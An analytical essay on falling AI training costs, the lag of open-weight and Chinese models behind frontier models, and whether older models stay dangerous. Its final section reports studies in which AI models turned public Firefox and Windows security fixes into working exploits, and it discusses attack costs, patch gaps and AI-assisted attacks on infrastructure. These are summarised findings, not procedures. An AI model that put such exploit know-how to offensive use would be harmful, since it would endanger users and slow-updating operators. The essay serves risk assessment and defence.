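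OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but it also scored lower on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

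Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use pretraining loss to set limits on themselves. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives a short account in English). Many took considerably fewer, and outsiders had tended to guess too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

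An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The method that gave $40 million for GPT-4 would give perhaps $70 million. On the old trend, the most expensive run of December 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

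So a new frontier model no longer necessarily costs more to train than the last. A developer can now improve its best model without a bigger final training run, and Kaplan thinks it might be possible to stay at the frontier indefinitely with runs below 10^26 operations.

The largest runs may still be growing, since the statement covers only "most" released models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, suspects that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Anthropic also had three unreleased models by November 2026, and the strongest scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best public model. Other companies may rely more on size.

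### Where the money goes instead

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Total spending has therefore kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity was growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

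AI that helps with research may push spending on experiments up further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute speeds it up by a factor of 2. A company whose AI suddenly does the work of many researchers therefore has good reason to buy more compute to test the AI's ideas. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, which brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, but the basic point seems right, because a lab needs compute to test new ideas.

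If most of the money goes on finding out what works, AI development looks more like the search for a new drug than like the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its budget on production plants. A follower who had the finished method could avoid much of that spending. But a drug company has to sell its molecule to anyone with a prescription, whereas an AI developer can sell answers and keep its method secret.

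### Estimating the fall in required compute

The other half of the pattern is the falling cost of matching an old model. To estimate how quickly the required compute falls, researchers need to know how much compute each model used, how capable it was and when it came out. Developers often keep the amount of compute secret. Capability tests also go out of date quickly, because models soon get nearly everything right.

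Epoch AI describes two approaches. The simpler one is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models. If the first took 10^25 operations and another took 10^23 two years later, the compute requirement fell tenfold a year. But a line may have only three or four models on it, so one outlier can change its slope a lot. Some lines imply that the requirement fell 30,000-fold in one year.

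The other approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, then assumes that

C = k ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software (the methods and data). When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

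To find k, the researchers compared large and small models that the same developer had built in the same way. They had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly fall was a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

These estimates all depend on those twelve models. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold falls, respectively. The third implies a twentyfold fall, and the researchers could not explain why it was so much larger. Their full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

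### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold

The older standard estimate, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, nearly a threefold fall each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later gains from reinforcement learning.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI safety institute MIRI in December 2025, gave a much higher estimate. It drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025 at a series of capability levels. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the analyst trusted most fell about 60-fold.

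A critic objected that this result was largely due to a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When such a model is the first to reach a level of capability, the next model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, but the field is unlikely to have improved that much in a week.

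When the analyst removed both models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that those models explained the result. But the critic was right that catching up with an inefficient developer is easier than catching up with an efficient one, and that a single rate doesn't show the difference.

The estimates also differ in whether they include *distilled* models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The 16- to 60-fold figure includes them, while the sixfold figure does not. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The inclusive rate applies to a follower that can learn from the leader's model, and a lower rate applies to one that has no access to such a model.

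The higher figure is also partly due to many recent models reasoning at length before they answer. These models need less training to reach a given score partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided some of these problems by running experiments. They trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known methods and data from each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

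That is probably too low for large models. Patel and Han worked at one ten-millionth the scale of a 10^26-operation run, left out reinforcement learning and used only public methods. Some improvements also matter more as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain from switching from an older design to the modern transformer was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Nobody has run the same comparison near frontier scale.

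| Source | Models or data from | What it counts | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public pretraining methods and data, small scale | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | about 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | Leading models, without distillation | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level, with distillation | 16- to 60-fold |

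Epoch AI's newsletter estimates a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says the number might change from day to day. The MIRI analyst's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. These intervals overlap widely, so the two estimates are closer than their central figures suggest. A fall of several-fold a year seems fairly secure because quite different methods agree on it, but I would not trust a more exact figure.

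### How long a follower waits for GPT-4

Take GPT-4's capability, which cost $40 million for the final run in March 2023, and a follower with $100,000 for a run of its own. If the price of computing stays the same, the waiting-time formula gives

ln(400) / ln(3) = 5.5 years at a threefold yearly fall

ln(400) / ln(60) = 1.5 years at a sixtyfold yearly fall

The follower would match GPT-4 in the late summer of 2028 at the lower rate and in the late summer of 2024 at the higher one. A different budget would change both waits, but the wait at the lower rate would always be 3.7 times as long.

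Sixtyfold a year is probably too fast for this capability. In the analysis that produced that figure, the compute needed for models at about GPT-4's level fell only about ninefold a year. At that rate, the wait is 2.8 years, until around the end of 2025.

Cheaper hardware also shortens the wait. The 28% fall in chips' value implies that they deliver 1.38 times as much computing per dollar each year. If so, the threefold rate becomes 4.1-fold, close to the fourfold yearly fall that the CNAS projection implies, and the wait drops from 5.5 years to 4.2. These dates leave out the follower's spending on staff, data and failed experiments, which $100,000 would not cover.

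### The price of using a model

Most people who want an old capability pay a company to run a model instead of training one themselves. Gundlach et al. estimate that the price of a capability bought this way falls five- to tenfold a year.

Higher figures are common. OpenAI has suggested 40-fold a year, and the analyst who made the 16- to 60-fold training estimate got a median of 37-fold for the price per token (a short piece of text). But newer models often write far more text while reasoning. If the price per token falls tenfold and a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. Gundlach and his co-authors counted the whole cost of completing each test, so their lower figure is a better guide to what a buyer pays.

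Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, which is why the estimate for better algorithms alone is only about threefold. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, sellers may be able to keep prices up even as their costs fall.

Training and running costs can move in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to use, because it needed many more tokens to reach an answer, and each token cost about the same.

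## Whether cheaper AI erodes the leaders' advantage, 2023–2026

Cheaper training helps both the leading AI developers and their followers. It narrows the gap between them only if the followers benefit more from it, or if the leaders run out of uses for extra capability.

### Two budgets and one efficiency gain

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as depending on how much its developer spends on training compute and how efficiently that money is used. They don't specify how steeply performance rises with spending, so suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points. A leader spending $1 billion scores 90, and a follower spending $10 million scores 70. Now suppose training becomes ten times more efficient.

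| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of scoring 90 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Leader's score with $1 billion | 90 | 100 |
| Follower's score with $10 million | 70 | 80 |

A score of 90 now costs $100 million, so more developers can reach it, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that the leader and the follower each gain 10 points without spending more, so the follower is still 20 points behind. After a second tenfold gain, the follower will reach 90, but the leader will be at 110.

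Leaders have also been raising their budgets. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest spenders. If the leader in the example spends $10 billion after the first efficiency gain, it scores 110 and its lead grows to 30 points.

### What could end the lead or preserve it

A ceiling on performance would end the lead once the follower also reached it. If no model can score above 100, the leader gets there after one tenfold gain and the follower after three. Some tasks also have a practical ceiling. An app that only has to recognise a fixed list of spoken commands gets no better when its model improves at rare words. Much office work may be similar. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two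 as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

A company can keep its customers even after rivals match its technology. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good competitor inconvenient. Early profits can also pay for larger operations than later entrants can match. Where rewards depend on outperforming rivals, as in trading, the leader can keep taking most of them even when little further improvement is possible.

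The example assumes that everyone gets the whole efficiency gain, which is increasingly unrealistic. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the follower becomes only five times as efficient instead of ten, it gains 7 points instead of 10 and falls 23 points behind. But secrecy may matter less than money at the very top. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that compute largely determines who leads, while better methods matter more for small models that match older performance.

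### The case for "meek" models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep outspending everyone else. A "meek" model is one that a developer trains or runs on a small budget. The argument starts from a standard formula for how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls with training compute:

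L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here L is the loss and C is the number of operations. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Only the second term can shrink, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so everyone gets 3.9 times as much effective compute per dollar each year. The follower's budget never changes. The leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following:

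| Years from start | Leader's budget for one model | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 14 | $55 billion | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then narrows, because the leader has little reducible loss left while the follower still has plenty. The 3.3 years are counted from the year when the follower's budget could still buy a leading model. That was about 2017 for a budget of $1,000 and 2019 for a budget equal to the cost of GPT-2, so the peak should already have passed. An older version of the formula, with a smaller exponent, puts the peak about ten years after the start.

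Even at a gap of 0.041, an ideal observer could tell which of the two models predicts human text better after reading only a few sentences. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a 5% chance of error, the observer needs about 2.65 divided by the gap, in tokens. That is 13 tokens at the peak and 65 after 14 years. A human judge would need far more.

The evidence for convergence was also mixed. The best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had been catching up quickly with the best models at any price. But when the paper used the number of parameters as a stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

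The most doubtful assumption in the model by Gundlach and his co-authors is that every AI system learns from the same fixed body of human text. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, which may teach skills that human text does not. The 1.7 figure does not measure any limit on those skills. Gundlach and his co-authors say they are unsure whether their model applies to this kind of training.

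### When a small difference in error matters

A year later, three of the same researchers and two colleagues gave a more general answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that two reasonable measures of the same models can give opposite results.

Suppose a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose also that the follower's model gets each step right 99% of the time and the leader's 99.9%. On a ten-step job, the follower's model succeeds about 90% of the time and the leader's about 99%. The follower's success rate falls to about 50% on a job of 69 steps, and the leader's on a job of 693.

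If both models make a tenth as many mistakes, they succeed at the ten-step job 99% and 99.9% of the time, so the difference shrinks from nine percentage points to one. But their longest jobs now have 693 and 6,931 steps, so the leader's is still ten times as long. A programmer who checks the code every few steps will hardly notice which model wrote it, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will notice the difference.

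The gap between the leader and its followers eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided that growth is reasonably smooth. A millionfold increase in compute, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, raises this double logarithm by only 7%. On most measures without a limit, then, the leader would keep its advantage as long as it kept increasing its spending exponentially.

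In chess, a program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so expensive engines no longer offer an advantage to anyone who just wants to beat humans. But extra strength still wins games against other engines.

These results describe the long run and don't specify when followers will catch up. On measures that do converge, the gap usually widens first, and secret methods can greatly delay convergence. The results are therefore consistent with leaders pulling away for a long time, even in tasks where followers will eventually catch up.

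### How far behind open-weight models are

In practice, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models by only a few months. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

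Epoch AI allows for uncertainty in the scores, so it can count a model as having caught up when the model's estimated score is still slightly lower. If Epoch AI required a strictly higher estimate, the four months would become six.

Another comparison, of 17 tests, found a longer lag on those with private questions. The longer lag may be more accurate, because developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests.

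Epoch AI also compared Chinese and American models from 2023 to 2025. Every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The longest lag was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. The seven-month average isn't directly comparable with the three-month average for open models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. The two studies used different tests for a match, and the open-weight group included American models such as Meta's Llama.

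*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which are based on a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published by the Chinese company Moonshot on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

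| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Open-weight, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Open-weight, nine public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight, eight private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Chinese, Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Best open-weight model, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
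| Best American open-weight model, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing, because Epoch AI's two averages for open models differ by only a month and cover periods of very different length. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab pulls ahead with an advance such as reasoning models, then others work out what it did and catch up. If so, an average over a few months could cover mainly a period when the gap was widening or one when it was narrowing.

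### Why followers are not further behind

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of the resulting lag. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 15 months behind. If both budgets also grow 2.4-fold a year, the lag is about 10 months.

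That is close to the lag on private tests and well above most of the others. The efficiency rate is too uncertain to settle which tests are right, but the comparison suggests that followers either can save compute in ways the leaders can't or are a little further behind than public tests imply.

Followers can save compute by copying ideas. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. Training on a leading model's outputs may help even more, and Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

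Even a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would have to train its own model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on training from rivals' outputs take effect.

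### What a lag in months hides

All of these lags are measured from the leader's release of a model, but the leader may have been using it privately for some time. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a follower that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. Some models may never be released, and Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was still unreleased.

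The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points, or 2 points a month. If the frontier started gaining 4 points a month, a follower that stayed four months behind would trail by 16 points. Even one release can widen the gap in points without changing the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a third index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 by then, but the lag would have been 3.4 months whether it had scored 55 or 90.

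Percentage gaps can also mislead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries at around 3%, the smallest on record. On a test marked out of 100, a model that scores 96 is 3% behind one that scores 99, but it makes four times as many mistakes.

Running the model also costs money. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If each parameter takes one byte, storing them fills the memory of 35 H100 chips, and answering questions takes extra memory. Renting 35 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $600,000 a year.

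Most users can avoid that bill by paying a hosting company for each question, which spreads the cost over many customers. Someone who wants to run a model at home has to wait for a smaller one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. That lag is more relevant to home users than the four-month one.

### How many can build it and how many can use it

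In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, OpenAI had the best released model, at 159 points. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had one within five points of it, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) each had one within ten. By this rough count, at least four organisations, all American, were at or near the frontier, and at least three more were a short distance behind. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the first four is unreliable.

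A year earlier, the best released model had been OpenAI's o3, at 147 points. By May 2026 at least eight organisations had matched or beaten it: the seven above and xAI. No Chinese model had reached o3's score by December 2025, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3 came out. Moonshot published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware, or the money to pay a hosting company, could then use, without OpenAI's permission, a model that outscored o3.

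The data therefore suggest that only a few developers can build the best models, while almost any organisation can use models as capable as last year's best. Neither the access effect nor the meek-models argument fully explains this, because in both a small developer has to wait until it can afford to train its own model. Once one developer catches up and releases its weights, everyone else can copy the model without training their own.

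Access to the same model weights doesn't give everyone the same power, because the five American cloud companies that hold most of the world's AI computing capacity can run far more copies of a model than a small firm can. This advantage matters a great deal for running a large research programme or serving millions of customers, though little for answering a single question.

Cheap access also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was available only through its own service. Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Amazon, by contrast, released Ergo as an open model in December. On Raschka's figures, if Chinese companies had published nothing, the best American open model would still have been about six months behind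 the frontier, compared with three months for Kimi.

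## Whether older AI becomes harmless or stays dangerous, 2025–2026

An old supercomputer's speed is a relative capability that loses value as rivals get faster machines, while the destructive power of a 1945-type bomb is absolute and lasts. Anyone can now download AI models about as capable as the best models from several months ago, so it matters whether an old model's capabilities lose their value like the supercomputer's speed or stay dangerous like the bomb.

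Whether older AI stays dangerous depends on the use. For each harmful use, the first question is whether the attacker must be ahead of the defender to cause harm. If so, the next questions are whether the defender can improve, how quickly the improvement reaches the people at risk, and who has to pay for it.

| Old capability | Must the attacker be ahead? | Can the defence improve? | How fast, and who pays |
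|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer used to outdo a rival | Yes | Yes | As soon as the rival buys a newer one |
| 1945-type bomb | No | Barely | – |
| AI attack on an up-to-date web browser | Yes | Yes | Days or weeks, mostly at the browser maker's cost |
| AI attack on old factory or hospital equipment | Yes | Often only by replacing it | Years, at the owner's cost |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Partly | Yes, for some diseases | Months to years, mostly at governments' cost |

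The last three rows could all describe the same model, because how dangerous a model is depends partly on its targets. A model that fails against one computer may still break into an older one.

### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

At hacking, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
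|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| US government tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Index combining several tests, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |

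The first three rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in the summer of 2026. An attack on the simulated network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, so a model that does well there might still fail against a well-guarded company. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that followers have been catching up.

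CAISI, which does similar testing for the US government, found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 in general ability and was closer to the frontier in hacking. It was still well below the strongest American models of the time.

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 171 for the two best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were four to five months old. The lag then grew because no better open model had appeared by mid-October.

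Old models are also cheap to use. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on AISI's network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford to try it on many more targets. Suppose one company in a thousand has left a password somewhere public, and a weak model is good enough to find it. The attacker would spend about $1,200 per victim at $1.19 per company, compared with $85,000 at $85 per company, which is more than many victims would be worth.

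### Turning security fixes into attacks

Firefox is open source, so anyone can read its security fixes, often before the update containing them reaches users. A skilled reader can work out from a fix what was wrong. The time between a fix becoming public and the update reaching users is called the *patch gap*. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update.

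Until recently, exploiting the patch gap took scarce expertise or access to a leading AI model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it. They gave the model only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack, or *exploit*. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could have lost saved passwords and files just by visiting a web page.

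Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline setting. The $1,000 therefore corresponds to the cost of one more bomb once the plants existed. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of the setup, though perhaps less of it, because they would not need to run a careful experiment.

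The result has other limits. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after the team spent around $100,000 on computing. That failure isn't much reassurance to Ament and colleagues, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. They make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

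Closed models had done similar work earlier. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI's team counted whole releases. A release can contain many fixes, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of them, so the open model's six out of six does not show that it was better than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also built exploits from eight of 21 Windows fixes, although Microsoft does not publish the source code, so keeping code secret gives only limited protection.

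Firefox now releases an update every week. If a fix becomes public just as one update goes out and reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to develop an attack has five to six and a half days in which every user is exposed. People who delay the update stay exposed for longer. At $1,000 a week, an attacker would spend $52,000 a year to keep up with every release.

That is a big change in the economics of browser security. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the industry's earlier aim of making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. The study also complicates the idea that a better model protects the defender. A leading model may find a flaw that an old model would miss, but once the defender publishes the fix, it gives the old model a strong hint about where to look.

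### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, many of them designed to test a company's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

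According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and established good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more thorough. An AI tool can check continuously, so it may find in minutes a forgotten key that had gone unnoticed for years. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

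In an earlier forecast covering the years to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups other than the most capable states to adapt commercial and open-source models rather than build their own. That forecast looks right so far.

Other countries reported similar trouble. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the daily rate in spring. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

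These reports fit the idea that old AI stays dangerous, but they are weak evidence about its cause. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August and the British rise began in September, which suggests a link. But the hacking tools were spreading too, and some attackers used stolen access to closed models, which might have been newer and stronger. The Japanese figure counts reports rather than attacks, so it could have jumped because companies were looking harder, or because one break-in at a shared supplier led many customers to file reports. None of the three agencies estimated how many attacks would have happened without AI, or how many used a downloaded model. Investigators would need to identify the model behind a large sample of attacks, which is difficult when the attacker runs it privately.

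The rise was also smaller than some had feared. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, later argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold without much visible effect, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

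A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Lambert's best point is that an exploit is only one of several steps. Someone using the Firefox attack would still need to get people to visit the page and then profit from what they took. But two or three months is a short trial, and criminals may take longer to reorganise around a new tool.

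### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Older AI may become less dangerous if defenders get the best models first and use them to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit with older ones. Anthropic tried this by initially limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

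If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and the defender's model finds them faster than programmers add new ones, an old model will eventually have none left to find. Its hacking ability would then matter as little as the speed of an old supercomputer. But after a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and the owner of each affected computer has to install it.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, which gives a simple condition. Suppose the leading model can find a certain flaw today, and an open model will be able to find it in L months. If the maker takes F months to find and fix the flaw, and a computer's owner takes I months to install the fix, that computer is safe from the open model when

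F + I < L

Suppose L is five months. A browser maker that needs one month for the fix, and whose users install it within a week, has more than three and a half months to spare. If a hospital scanner's manufacturer takes three months to produce a fix and the hospital installs updates once a year, the scanner could be vulnerable for up to ten months after the open model arrives. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the scanner stays vulnerable until the hospital replaces it.

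The condition assumes that the open model has to find the flaw unaided, which understates the risk to defenders. Epoch AI's experiment shows that publishing a fix can let a weaker model exploit the flaw sooner. For defenders who update slowly, the danger may begin on the day the fix comes out rather than after L months.

Owners are often slow to install software fixes. A Verizon report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* found that flaws with existing fixes account for a huge share of real-world harm. Attackers used to need time and specialist skill to turn a fix into a working exploit, which gave owners a chance to update. Anthropic estimates that one person can now do this for a month's fixes in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

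The risk is greatest for old equipment. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. It blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment. But the organisation that would pay for new equipment often suffers only part of the harm from an attack. For example, a water company's customers lose their supply, but the company decides when to replace its control system.

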